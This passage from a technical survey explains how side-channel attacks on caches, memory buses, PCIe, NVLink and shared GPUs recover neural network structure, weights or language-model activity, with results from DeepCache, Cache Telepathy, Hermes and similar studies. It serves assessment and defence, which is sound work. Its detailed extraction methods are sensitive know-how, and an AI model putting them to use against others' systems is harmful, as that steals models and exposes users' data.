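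Compilers split a layer's matrix arithmetic into small blocks so that the data each block needs stays in the cache. The best block size depends on the layer's dimensions. In one of the paper's examples, the compiler divides a layer's 128 input channels into groups of 8 and its 256 output channels into groups of 32. It divides layers with other dimensions differently, which changes how they use the cache. Each layer appears in the trace as a repeating pattern, and the pattern and the number of repeats together identify the layer.

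Real traces are too noisy to read by eye, so DeepCache uses two neural networks. The first turns a piece of a trace into a short list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for two recordings of the same layer and different lists for different layers, so it learns to ignore noise. The second learns to reproduce the trace row by row. It does this well except at the boundaries between repeats of a pattern, so counting these failures gives the number of repeats. The attacker then looks for the closest match in a database of layers they have compiled and recorded themselves.

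The team collected 372 layers from 30 image classifiers and tested the attack on VGG16 and ResNet18, which they kept out of the training data. The table gives the share of layer types and layer settings that DeepCache recovered correctly.

| Cache and item recovered | ResNet18, TVM | VGG16, TVM | ResNet18, Glow | VGG16, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, layer types | 95.2% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 81.3% |
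| L1, layer settings | 96.2% | 89.5% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| Last-level cache, layer types | 95.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-level cache, layer settings | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last-level cache gave better results than the L1 cache, even though reading it is slower and noisier. The team attributed 9 of the 12 L1 mistakes to featureless traces, in which the victim appeared to use the whole cache all the time. Glow had sometimes optimised the code poorly. One loop read enough data to fill the 32 KB L1 cache twice, which hid any pattern. The last-level cache was too large for the loop to fill, so the pattern remained visible there. A model whose L1 traces show nothing may therefore still leak through the last-level cache, which, unlike the L1 cache, an attacker on another core can reach.

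An attacker using DeepCache can also spot some errors because a wrongly identified layer often resembles its closest match only weakly. He can then go through the next-best matches and pick one whose input and output sizes fit the neighbouring layers. This method could correct most of DeepCache's L1 errors, although a person had to check the result. A layer unlike any in the database should also match weakly until the attacker adds it.

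The attack doesn't observe the connections between layers. The team counted *N* × 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> possible arrangements for a network with *N* layers, or more than ten million for either test network. Two layers can connect only if their sizes fit, and this rule left 16 arrangements for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. The attacker would have to choose among them by other means.

Compilers also fuse operations, for instance by combining a convolution and the activation after it into one piece of code. An attacker expecting two events would then see only one. DeepCache partly avoids this problem by treating a layer and its activation as a single unit. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024) trains a model to recognise the fused patterns that TVM produces in GPU traces.

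These results show that compiling a model doesn't hide its structure, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. The tests covered one desktop processor and only two victim networks. The last-level cache attack relied on large memory pages, which Google's Cloud Run doesn't offer its customers. The attacker could also run the victim model at any time, though the inputs could be random noise.

### Current frameworks and language models

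Newer work confirms that shared libraries still leak information. *BridgeHammer* (2026), an attack that corrupts a model's weights in memory, uses Flush+Reload on a function in OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models. It does this to time the corruption, not to learn the network's structure. DeepRecon's function list is out of date, but an attacker can make a new one for any open-source framework. Compilation, which PyTorch has offered since version 2.0, is a bigger obstacle because a compiled model may no longer call a separate library function for each layer.

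Recent cache attacks on language models have mostly tried to recover the text being processed. A language model begins by looking up each token (a word or part of a word) in a large table, and the row it reads depends on the token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attacker who opens the same model file as the victim and uses Flush+Reload to see which rows the victim reads. The attacker can already read the file, so the model's structure is not secret in that setting. The CPU's cache doesn't reveal lookups that happen on the GPU. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) instead reconstructs a local model's output from cache traces.

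It is less clear how much these attacks would reveal about a private transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer repeats nearly the same block many times, so the order of its layers is easy to guess, and the main unknowns are the number and size of the blocks. These attacks are best at counting repeats. Liu, Yuan and colleagues expect DeepCache to extend to older language networks, because compilers break those networks down into fully connected layers. The same argument may apply to transformers, which also consist largely of such layers, but they tested only image classifiers.

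## Recovering layer sizes from matrix multiplication

DeepRecon reveals that a convolutional layer ran, but not how many filters it has or how wide they are. Cache Telepathy finds these sizes by monitoring the math library the framework uses. Yan and colleagues described the attack in a 2018 preprint. Their revised version, published at USENIX Security in 2020, adds tests that weaken one of the original claims.

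Frameworks commonly compute both convolutional and fully connected layers with the same library routine, general matrix multiplication (GEMM). A layer's structure determines the sizes of its matrices, and GEMM takes more steps for larger matrices. An attacker who can count the steps can therefore infer the matrix sizes and, from them, the layer's structure.

### From layers to matrices

Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix gives an *m* × *n* matrix. The attacker wants to recover *m*, *k* and *n* for every multiplication.

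In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The framework puts each input in a row of the first matrix and each neuron's weights in a column of the second. So *k* is the number of values entering the layer, *n* is the number of neurons, and *m* is the batch size, the number of inputs the network processes together.

A convolutional layer takes more rearranging because its filters slide across the image. An early layer in ResNet-50 applies 64 filters, each 3 × 3, to a 56 × 56 image with 64 channels. At each position, a filter covers 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers. The framework copies these into one row of the input matrix for each of the 3,136 positions. It writes each filter as a column of 576 weights, so the filter matrix has 576 rows and 64 columns. One multiplication then produces the layer's whole output for one image.

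The attacker works backwards from the dimensions of the filter matrix. The matrix has 64 columns, so the layer has 64 filters. Dividing its 576 rows by the previous layer's 64 output channels gives 9, whose square root is 3, so each filter is 3 by 3. This calculation has to assume square filters, which nearly all modern networks use, because a 2 by 4 filter would produce a matrix of the same size as a 1 by 8 filter.

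| Part of the structure | How the attacker calculates it |
|---|---|
| Neurons in a fully connected layer | *n* |
| Filters in a convolutional layer | *n* |
| Filter width | square root of (*k* ÷ the previous layer's *n*) |
| Padding | difference between this layer's *m* and the previous layer's, once the filter width is known |
| Width of a pooling step or stride | about the square root of (the previous layer's *m* ÷ this layer's *m*) |
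| Number of fully connected layers | number of multiplications |
| Number of convolutional layers | number of multiplications ÷ batch size |

Padding is the border of zeros that lets a filter reach the edge of the image. If the image is *W* positions wide, the filter is *F* wide and the framework adds *Z* zeros to each row, the filter fits in *W* − *F* + *Z* + 1 places. Yan and colleagues omit the "+ 1" from their formula. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) includes it. For the ResNet-50 layer above, two zeros per row give 56 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 56, so the output is as wide as the input.

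The attacker needs the batch size to use the last row of the table. A fully connected layer handles a whole batch in one multiplication, but a convolutional layer does a separate multiplication for each image, so the attacker gets the batch size by counting consecutive identical multiplications.

### Counting blocks

The matrices are usually too big for the processor's caches, so the library works on them in blocks. It copies a block of *P* rows and *Q* columns from the first matrix into a buffer sized for the L2 cache, and a block of *Q* rows and *R* columns from the second into a buffer sized for the L3 cache. It multiplies the two, then moves on to the next pair. The block sizes are in OpenBLAS's public source code. On Yan and colleagues' test machine, *P* was 512, *Q* was 256 and *R* was 16,384 for double-precision numbers.

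The attacker monitors the two functions that copy blocks, one for each matrix, and counts the calls. Each function contains a loop, so a single call runs the same code many times and appears in the recording as a cluster of accesses. Stray noise from Flush+Reload rarely forms such clusters. With Prime+Probe, false signals often last for several measurements in a row, so the attacker discards clusters that are too short or that come at irregular intervals.

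Counting alone gives a dimension only to within a block. Suppose that *P* is 320 and the attacker counts five blocks along *m*. All he knows so far is that *m* lies between 1,281 and 1,600. He can narrow this down by timing the blocks, because OpenBLAS doesn't leave one small block at the end. It takes the last full block together with the remainder and splits them equally between the last two blocks. If a block's running time is proportional to its size, then:

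*m* = (iterations − 2) · *P* + 2 · (*t*<sub>small</sub> / *t*<sub>normal</sub>) · *P*

Here "iterations" is the number of blocks, *t*<sub>normal</sub> is the time for a full block and *t*<sub>small</sub> is the time for the last one. The three full blocks account for 960 rows. If the last block takes 0.75 times as long as a full one, the last two blocks have 240 rows each, so *m* is 1,440. If the attacker misjudged the ratio as 0.80, the result would be 1,472. Only the sizes of the last two blocks depend on this ratio, so the relative error shrinks as the matrix grows.

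The attacker finds *k* in the same way, using *Q*. He can measure *n* more precisely, because the library copies the second matrix in narrow strips, each 24 columns wide for double-precision numbers on the test machine. For example, a count of eleven strips puts *n* between 241 and 264. Designers often choose a multiple of 64 for the number of filters, and the only one in that range is 256. Yan and colleagues recovered *n* with negligible error for every layer they tested.

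A library can't easily stop leaking these counts. Without blocking, matrix multiplication would use the cache very inefficiently, and Yan and colleagues expect that milder changes to the blocking would only slightly hinder an attacker. They instead suggest defences outside the library, such as cache partitioning.

### Ranges and how to narrow them

The timing method fails when a dimension is no more than twice the block size. With a block size *P* of 320, the library splits 500 rows into two blocks of 250, and 600 into two of 300. The attacker counts two blocks in both cases and has no full block to compare them with, so he learns only that *m* lies between 321 and 640.

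ResNet-50's 16 repeated units come in four sizes, which Yan and colleagues call modules. The attack measured *m* and *k* accurately in the first module and in most of the fourth, but gave only ranges for most layers of the second and third. All the VGG-16 layers they tested have matrices large enough to measure accurately.

A layer's *k* must equal the previous layer's *n* multiplied by the square of the filter width, which is a whole number. This rules out most values in a range. For one layer in the second module, the attack put *k* between 68 and 384, and it had measured the previous layer's *n* as 118. A filter width of 1 gives a *k* of 118, which is in the range, but a width of 2 gives 472, which is too large, so the filter must be 1 by 1. The measured 118 was slightly off, and the attacker corrects it to 128, the nearest multiple of 64.

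The same reasoning works for image size. The last layer of the first module had a measured *m* of 3,072, and the next layer's *m* was somewhere between 524 and 1,536. If a pooling step or stride shrank the image, the ratio of the two values must be close to a square number. Only a ratio of 4 fits, so the image halved in width and height. The true values were 3,136 and 784. The first measurement was about 2% too low, but this didn't affect the inferred ratio.

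Some of these corrections depend on the designer making conventional choices. Lou and colleagues tested a network whose three sections had 33, 66 and 132 filters, which rounding to multiples of 64 would have wrongly turned into 64, 64 and 128. They relied on convention themselves when they measured an *m* between 961 and 1,280, the range for four blocks of 320. They correctly guessed 1,024 because 32 by 32 is a common image size. An attacker facing an unusual custom network can't count on such guesses and should keep more candidates than the published totals suggest.

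### Finding shortcuts from the gaps

Matrix sizes can also show how the layers connect. Between two multiplications, the framework finishes processing one layer's output and prepares the next layer's input. The time this takes normally depends on the size of both. If a shortcut ends there, the framework also has to add two outputs, so the gap is longer than expected from the input and output sizes.

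The framework can add only outputs of equal size, so the attacker finds where a shortcut began by looking for an earlier layer whose output dimensions match those of the layer where it ends. In the first module of ResNet-50, an unusually long gap after the fourth layer indicated that a shortcut ended there, and only the first layer had a matching output. The sizes of the first and second layers also ruled out a direct connection between them, so the attacker could conclude that they began two separate branches, as they do in ResNet-50.

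In the third and fourth modules, the matrices were so small that the addition took too little time to notice. Lou and colleagues found a different obstacle in networks designed by automated search. Every junction in their network adds two inputs, whether or not one arrives by a shortcut, so the gaps don't reveal which junctions have shortcuts.

### Results with OpenBLAS and MKL

Yan and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3 processor and an 8 MB last-level cache. The networks ran in the Keras framework, which used Theano for the computation. The attacker and victim were separate processes on different cores under one operating system, and the victim used a single thread.

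The table gives the number of candidate structures left after each attack.

| Cache technique | Library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush+Reload | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload | Intel MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe | Intel MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

These counts cover five convolutional layers of VGG-16 and the four modules of ResNet-50, because the team treated the other convolutional layers as repeats. The counts also exclude VGG-16's three fully connected layers. The published paper gives a starting total of 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> for VGG-16, compared with more than 10<sup>35</sup> in the preprint, which counted all 16 layers.

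Multiplying larger and larger matrices until the number of blocks rose by one revealed MKL's block sizes. MKL works much like OpenBLAS on large matrices, but it handles small ones with a single loop and skips the copying. For small matrices, the attacker can therefore count steps along only the longest dimension and has to estimate the product of the other two from timing. Prime+Probe was too noisy for this. Small matrices account for most of the enormous number of candidate architectures for ResNet-50, and leaving out the fourth module reduces that number to 41,472.

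The 2018 preprint reported the same results for Flush+Reload and claimed that Prime+Probe was just as accurate, but gave no separate counts for it. The 2020 paper supports that claim for OpenBLAS and contradicts it for MKL. Flush+Reload no longer works between cloud customers, so an attacker on another account is limited to Prime+Probe, and the two Prime+Probe rows show that the choice of library makes a large difference. Even so, MKL is not a reliable defence, because it still left only 1,936 candidates for VGG-16 and any protection it gives disappears for large matrices.

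An attacker who wants a working copy has to train the candidates and compare them. Yan and colleagues put the cost at about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and more than $884,000 for 6,144, assuming two GPU-days per candidate at the 2020 price of $3 an hour. At the same rate, 1,936 candidates would cost about $279,000. An attacker who recognises ResNet-50 on the list does not need to train the rest, so these totals matter mainly for custom networks.

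### What the matrix sizes leave open

A pooling layer and a stride of the same width shrink the image equally, so the attacker can't tell them apart from the matrix sizes. This probably explains the 16 candidates for VGG-16. The image shrinks four times between the five layers counted, and each shrinkage has two possible explanations, giving 2⁴ = 16 combinations. An attacker who shares the framework's library with the victim can tell pooling from a stride by monitoring the library's pooling functions, as function-call attacks do. Lou and colleagues also found that pooling made the gap between multiplications nearly 1.5 times as long as normal.

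Convolutional and fully connected layers can produce the same pattern of matrix multiplication calls. Lou and colleagues argue that Cache Telepathy therefore needs to know the network's family in advance. In practice, a layer's position helps tell them apart, since fully connected layers usually come at the end.

Depthwise convolutions make the batch count unreliable, because a layer with 33 channels looks like a batch of 33 images. Lou and colleagues told the two apart by the gaps between multiplications, which are much shorter in a depthwise convolution.

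The activation function doesn't affect the matrix sizes, so the attacker can't infer it from them. The attacker can instead check whether the victim calls the standard math library after a layer, since computing sigmoid or tanh generally involves such a call and computing ReLU doesn't. This check can't distinguish ReLU from its close variants.

### Newer libraries, number formats and matrix units

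Lou and colleagues repeated the method with PyTorch 1.7.0 and OpenBLAS 0.3.13, so it doesn't depend on Theano. They used it as a defense, in which a company builds a distinctive sequence of operations into its network and then uses the cache to check whether a suspect program contains it. They could still identify the operations after adding random timing noise of up to 30%.

The formula doesn't work for compiled models because their block sizes vary from layer to layer. DeepCache, by Liu and colleagues, matches whole cache patterns instead.

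Low-precision formats store each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the memory a matrix occupies but not its number of rows or columns. This weakens the suggestion by Yan and colleagues that these formats make the matrices smaller and so harder to measure. Low precision could still help the defender indirectly, if the library responds by using larger blocks and more dimensions fall below two blocks. When Lou and colleagues limited each weight to two possible values, the network ran about 20 times faster, but the pattern of calls stayed similar. Setting as many as 90% of the weights to zero didn't hide the pattern either.

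Recent Intel server processors have a dedicated matrix unit, the Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which the processor in the Cache Telepathy experiments lacked. Faster arithmetic should give the attacker fewer measurements per block and rougher timing ratios, but a library that still works in blocks would still reveal their number. Assessing a model on such a processor requires measuring the leak again, because the old block sizes and candidate counts will not carry over. AMX may also add a separate leak. *THOR* (2025) describes a timing side channel in the unit that depends on the values it multiplies, whereas Cache Telepathy depends only on the sizes of the matrices.

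## Recovering structure from memory and bus traffic

Cache Telepathy does not work on a model that runs on a GPU or an accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks. But these chips still move inputs, weights and results through memory and across buses, and the amount and timing of that traffic depend on the network's structure.

Researchers use the term "bus attack" for two methods. In one, the attacker reads the traffic itself, which requires a probe on the wires or control of the machine's system software. In the other, the attacker measures contention, the slowdown in their own memory accesses when the victim uses memory heavily. Attackers have recovered exact structures and even whole models by reading the traffic. Contention has given them much less, but an ordinary co-located process can measure it.

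### Encrypted data, visible addresses

In 2018, Hua and colleagues worked out a network's structure from memory addresses, which stay visible even when the data is encrypted. Their attacker can feed inputs to the accelerator and observe the address of every read and write to its external memory.

The memory addresses show where each layer begins. The accelerator writes a layer's output to memory and the next layer reads it back, so a read from a region it has just written marks a new layer. The addresses also show shortcut connections, where a layer reads the output of a layer further back than the previous one.

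The attacker then counts how much memory each layer reads and writes. This gives him three totals, which depend on the layer's sizes. For a square image *W*<sub>in</sub> positions wide with *D*<sub>in</sub> channels, and square filters *F* wide:

- input values = *W*<sub>in</sub>² × *D*<sub>in</sub>
- output values = *W*<sub>out</sub>² × *D*<sub>out</sub>
- weights = *F*² × *D*<sub>in</sub> × *D*<sub>out</sub>

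Each layer's input size must also match the size of the output it reads. With stride *S* and *P* zeros of padding on each side, a convolution's output is (*W*<sub>in</sub> − *F* + 2*P*)/*S* + 1 positions wide, and a pooling step may then shrink it. Every size must be a whole number. Together these rules eliminate most combinations, but not all.

The last convolutional layer of AlexNet shows why some ambiguity remains. It applies 256 filters, each 3 × 3, to a 13 × 13 image with 384 channels, and pooling reduces the result to 6 × 6. That makes 9,216 output values and 884,736 weights. A layer with 64 filters, each 6 × 6, and no pooling can produce a 12 × 12 output, which gives the same two totals. Hua and colleagues list six possible versions of this layer, two of the first layer, and two of the second and third layers taken together, for a total of 24 possible structures for AlexNet.

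Hua and colleagues trained the candidate structures for AlexNet, which reached accuracies between 46.5% and 58.8%. The true structure reached 57.3%, and three incorrect ones did slightly better. An attacker who only wants an accurate classifier therefore doesn't need to identify the true structure.

SqueezeNet, a small network with branches and shortcuts, left 329 valid combinations. The attacker could cut these to nine by assuming that the designer had repeated one block throughout, as designers usually do. The candidates already differed clearly in accuracy after three passes through the training data, so the attacker could discard the weak ones without the roughly 70 passes used in SqueezeNet's original training.

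Weerasena and Mishra (2023) later narrowed the AlexNet list to a single structure by observing activity inside the chip. Their paper, *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, studies accelerators whose many small processing units pass values directly to their neighbours. As a filter slides across the image, a unit can get some of the values it needs from its neighbour and has to fetch only the rest. The number of fetches depends on the filter width and the stride, which gives the attacker further equations. Weerasena and Mishra report recovering the full structures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and the object detector YOLOv2, although they had to assume typical settings for pooling layers.

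This attacker needs even more access than the one in 2018. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who can reach only the external memory and data bus, those who can reach structures inside the chip, and those who insert malicious circuits during design or manufacture. Weerasena and Mishra give such a circuit, a hardware Trojan, as an example of how their attacker might gain access. A customer who rents time on the same machine can do none of these things.

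### Weights from skipped zeros

Encryption normally keeps the weights secret even when the addresses are visible. Hua and colleagues found an exception in accelerators that save time by not writing zeros to memory. ReLU replaces every negative output with zero, so a large share of a layer's outputs are zeros. An attacker can therefore count the writes to learn how many outputs were positive.

An attacker who can choose the inputs can use this to learn about individual weights. Suppose only one pixel of the image is non-zero, with value *x*. An output that this pixel reaches through a weight *w* equals *wx* + *b*, where *b* is the filter's bias, the constant it adds to every sum. As the attacker varies *x*, the output starts or stops appearing in the traffic when *wx* + *b* = 0. At that point *w*/*b* = −1/*x*, so the attacker learns the weight relative to the bias. These ratios determine the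 filter's weights and bias up to a common scale factor.

For this stage, the attacker needs to see only the memory writes, but the accelerator must skip zeros. An assessor should therefore ask the hardware vendor whether the amount of memory traffic changes with the input. If it does, the users' data may be exposed as well as the model. Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, using networks that skip unimportant calculations as they run. The pattern of memory accesses varied with the input, and the team used it to infer the network's output.

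### Learning the layer sequence of a GPU

A GPU follows a more complicated schedule than the 2018 accelerator did. It runs each layer as one or more kernels (small GPU programs), and its caches absorb part of the memory traffic, so the totals on the memory bus may not equal the sizes of the layers.

DeepSniffer, presented at the ASPLOS conference in 2020, learns from examples how to infer a network's layers instead of solving equations. The attacker records how long each kernel runs and how much memory it reads and writes, and a trained model converts this recording into a sequence of layers. The 2019 preprint, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, compares this task to speech recognition. Speech software uses the fact that some words often follow others, and DeepSniffer similarly uses common patterns in network design, where two pooling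 layers rarely appear in a row. The attacker then works out the layers' connections and possible sizes from the memory traffic.

The DeepSniffer preprint reports recovering model structures from an ordinary commercial GPU with very small differences from the true ones. Knowing the recovered structure reportedly improved the success rate of inputs crafted to fool the victim model by 50.4%, compared with not knowing it. Because the attacker physically taps the buses, the result doesn't show that another program on the device could do the same.

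### Copying a whole model from PCIe

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), presented at USENIX Security in 2021, recovered both structure and weights. The weights crossed the PCIe bus unencrypted on their way to the GPU, so the attacker could read them instead of inferring them. The paper considers a company that sells its model inside a device, such as a surveillance system. The company may protect the software with disk encryption and a trusted execution environment, but the customer can still open the case and connect a protocol analyser, a commercial instrument that records bus traffic.

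Making sense of the recording took a lot of work. Processing one image produced millions of packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful, and many arrived out of order. NVIDIA doesn't publish the format of the commands, and nothing in the traffic names the type of a layer. The team solved this in two stages:

1. Before the attack, they ran models they knew and recorded which kernel the GPU used for each type of layer. They also worked out the format of the commands that copy data and start kernels.
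2. During the attack, they put the packets in order, extracted these commands, and used the kernels to identify the layers. The copied data included the weights.

The attack reconstructed three networks (a small one for handwritten digits, a VGG and a ResNet) on three NVIDIA graphics cards released between 2014 and 2018. Each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes and needed only one image, which could be anything. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals.

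Zhu and colleagues show that protecting the CPU and the GPU separately isn't enough if the link between them is unprotected. Recent data-centre GPUs offer a confidential-computing mode that encrypts this link. Encryption would stop an analyser on the link from reading the weights, but the analyser could still record the size and timing of transfers. A classifier shipped to customers on ordinary graphics cards lacks this protection and should count as exposed to anyone who can open the case.

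### How layers appear as changes in bandwidth

An attacker who can't read the traffic may still be able to measure its bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second. An accelerator can't hold a whole network's weights in its internal memory, so it loads them in pieces called tiles. The software chooses the size and number of tiles to suit each layer's dimensions. A recording of the bandwidth therefore shows a series of bursts whose height, length and spacing change when a new layer starts. If two neighbouring layers are identical, their bursts are too, and the boundary between them is hard to see.

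*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) tests how much memory traffic reveals when both the data and the addresses are encrypted. The team built an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip and added a counter that recorded how much data the accelerator read, sampling 250,000 times a second. Software first looked for the boundaries between layers, then a classifier matched each layer to a catalogue of layers the team had measured in advance.

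The table gives the results when the team set the software to find every boundary.

| Network | Layer boundaries | Reported boundaries that were real | Layers identified correctly, given the true boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 64% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 33% | 87.7% |

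The paper reports that 95.3% of all layers were identified correctly, but this figure assumes that the attacker already knows where every layer starts and ends. The attack recovered the structure of simple networks but fell well short on ResNet-50, where two out of three reported boundaries were false, so layer identification would have started from mostly wrong segments. The team attributes this to the very short layers in ResNets, which its software was too coarse to separate, and expects tuning to help. The paper's text puts the overall boundary detection rate at 73.9%, which is lower than the rate in its table.

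Banerjee and colleagues had the attacker read their counter directly, as a malicious cloud operator might. They argue that an ordinary program sharing the accelerator could get the same information from drops in its own bandwidth, but they didn't test this. This would be harder because the program would have to create its own traffic, and each measurement would take longer and include traffic from other programs.

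### An ordinary app against a model on the same chip

Phones and many embedded devices put the CPU and GPU on one chip, where they share main memory. In the master's thesis *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks* (Colorado School of Mines, 2022), Cieslewicz used this arrangement to test a software-only contention attack. The attacker is an app on the CPU, like one a user might install from an app store, and the victim is an image classifier on the GPU. The app has no access to the GPU or to hardware performance counters.

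The app repeatedly copies a block of data in memory and times each copy. The block has to be too big for the CPU's caches, or the copying never reaches main memory. On the test device, an NVIDIA Xavier AGX, the app used a 13 MB block. It copied about 49 GB per second when nothing else was running, and less whenever the GPU was using memory. A model based on speech recognition then turned the recorded speeds into a sequence of layers. Cieslewicz trained it on randomly generated networks that combined typical features of VGG and ResNet.

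The attack recovered the order in which convolutional and pooling layers ran, but not their sizes or connections. The thesis reports an average error of 5%, counting each missing, extra or wrong layer as one error. The error was 2.5% on new random networks and higher on well-known ones: 8% for VGG-19, 10% for ResNet-34, 13.6% for VGG-16 (three mistakes in a sequence of 22 steps) and 17% for ResNet-18.

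Some of the errors occurred because the app measured too slowly, taking 0.7 milliseconds per measurement. An average convolutional layer in VGG-19 lasted about 3.5 milliseconds, but a pooling layer lasted only 0.3, so for most pooling layers, every measurement also included activity from another layer. Later layers also run faster, and most of the errors occurred there.

The test conditions helped the attacker in ways that a real app couldn't count on:

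- The app ran on two CPU cores from which the operating system had excluded all other work. Setting this up normally takes administrator rights.
- The program running the victim sent the app a signal when each run started.
- The attack combined 150 recordings of each network. Accuracy changed little above about 25 recordings but was noticeably worse with fewer than ten.

An unprivileged program can detect a classifier's layers through shared memory, but error rates would probably be higher than those published for an app on somebody's phone. Modern networks are also harder to recover because they have many short layers and the attack can't detect branches. As with DeepRecon's wrong counts, an attacker could still use a partly wrong layer sequence to recognise a well-known network.

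### Links between GPUs

NVIDIA connects the GPUs in large servers with a fast link called NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks through this link, with the attacker and victim using different GPUs that share a connection.

An attacker can send data over the link and time it, which requires no special privileges. They can also read NVIDIA's performance counters, some of which total the traffic of every program on the link. A driver update lets administrators restrict these counters, but an attacker who controls their own virtual machine can install an older driver.

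Zhang and colleagues identified which of 18 programs the victim was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and 100% is perfect.) The programs included scientific simulations and deep-learning workloads. They also identified which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing with Blender, a 3D graphics program, with a score of 91.56%. Neither test recovered a network's layers. The attacker learns only the type of workload, and must have recorded the same program beforehand.

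On Google's cloud, the team identified Blender characters from a separate virtual machine with a score above 88%. This attack relied on the performance counters. The two machines' traffic didn't compete for the NVLink connection, so the attacker had no contention to time. The NVLink contention and cross-VM results therefore come from different experiments.

The tests used P100 and V100 GPUs, from 2016 and 2017, with later versions of NVLink left for future work. A small classifier such as ResNet-50 is also an unlikely target, because it fits easily on one GPU and does not need to send its layers' data to another.

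### Separate GPUs that share host memory

Giving each customer a separate GPU closes the channels inside a single GPU, but the GPUs may still share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can leak through this memory even without NVLink. An attacker with ordinary rights rents one GPU and runs a program on it that repeatedly reads his own data from main memory, while the victim uses another GPU attached to the same memory controller. The attacker times these reads without sending the victim anything.

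The signal depends mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim's GPU writes to. Before a GPU can access main memory, a part of the server called the IOMMU translates its addresses. The IOMMU stores recent translations, but if the GPU accesses many pages, the IOMMU must look up new ones in main memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads. In a controlled test at 4 GB per second, writes to a small area barely slowed the attacker's reads, while writes to a large area delayed each read by about 80 nanoseconds. Switching off the IOMMU removed the delay, and switching it back on restored it. On another server, the delay also disappeared when the victim used a different memory controller.

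Song and colleagues used this channel against language models, which generate text one token at a time. The attacker estimates the length of an answer from how long his reads stay slow. On models set up to keep part of their data in main memory, the estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly when the team fixed the lengths in advance, with a correlation of 0.99. When a model ended its own answers, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

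These correlations cover only the cases in which the attacker could tell one request from the next, which he could do for six of nine newly started victim processes. Requests had to be a couple of seconds apart, and other activity had to keep the server's memory busy, although the attacker could create that activity himself. He could sometimes also tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. This worked on two Qwen models, was unreliable on Llama and failed on Mistral, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

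The attack failed against a standard production system. The team ran a 7-billion-parameter model with vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and LMCache, which moves some of the model's working data to main memory. They tried four settings, including one with 48 simultaneous requests and another chosen to make leaks more likely. The attacker's score for detecting whether the model was active stayed between 0.495 and 0.497, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

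Traffic peaked at 8.47 GB per second in one of these tests, which would have been enough for a leak if sustained, but LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with pauses between them. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the team found no leak when the average rate was below about 2 GB per second. That threshold comes from one run on one type of server, so it's a rough guide, not a safety limit. An assessor should find out whether the model keeps writing to main memory while it runs, as it may if its operator has set it up to store part of its data there.

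None of these experiments recovered model structure, and the channel looks poorly suited to doing so. The team sorted the victim's memory use into five sizes with only 42% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. The attacker gets at most about 800 measurements a second, while a small classifier can finish an image on a GPU in a few milliseconds. Only writes from the GPU to main memory produced a strong signal, but a classifier's weights travel the other way, and the GPU needs to send back only a short list of scores.

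## Recovering structure on a shared GPU

An attacker who times host memory from a neighbouring GPU can tell when a model is busy, but learns nothing about its layers. An attacker's program running on the same GPU as the model shares much more hardware with it. How much they share depends on how the operator allocates the GPU.

| Arrangement | How programs use the GPU | What they still have in common |
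|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | One program at a time, in short turns | The scheduler, and caches that still hold the last program's data |
| Concurrent kernels | Several programs at once | Caches, memory and computing units |
| Linked GPUs | One GPU each, joined by a fast link | The link, and any cache that other GPUs can reach through it |
| Memory unified with the CPU | CPU and GPU programs use one pool of memory | The memory, and the caches or driver software that manage it |
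| MIG partitions | A separate part of one GPU each | Power and temperature sensors, some address-translation hardware and, between containers, the driver |

NVIDIA GPUs use time slicing by default. An operator can turn on the Multi-Process Service (MPS) to run several programs at once if they are written with CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is available only on certain server GPUs from 2020 onwards, and an administrator has to set it up.

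In papers on GPU attacks, "recovering" a model often means only picking its name from a list of models the attacker recorded beforehand. The name gives the attacker the whole structure of a public model, but it will be wrong for a custom network, as with DeepRecon's decision trees. To rebuild an unknown network, the attacker must work out its layers one by one, which few GPU attacks have attempted.

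### Time slicing

*Leaky DNN*, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues presented at the DSN conference in 2020, exploits the extra work caused by switching between programs on a GPU. During the victim's turn, its data pushes the attacker's data out of the GPU's caches. The attacker has to fetch that data again on the next turn, and the amount of refetching depends on what the victim was doing. The attacker measures this with performance counters, which record hardware events on the GPU.

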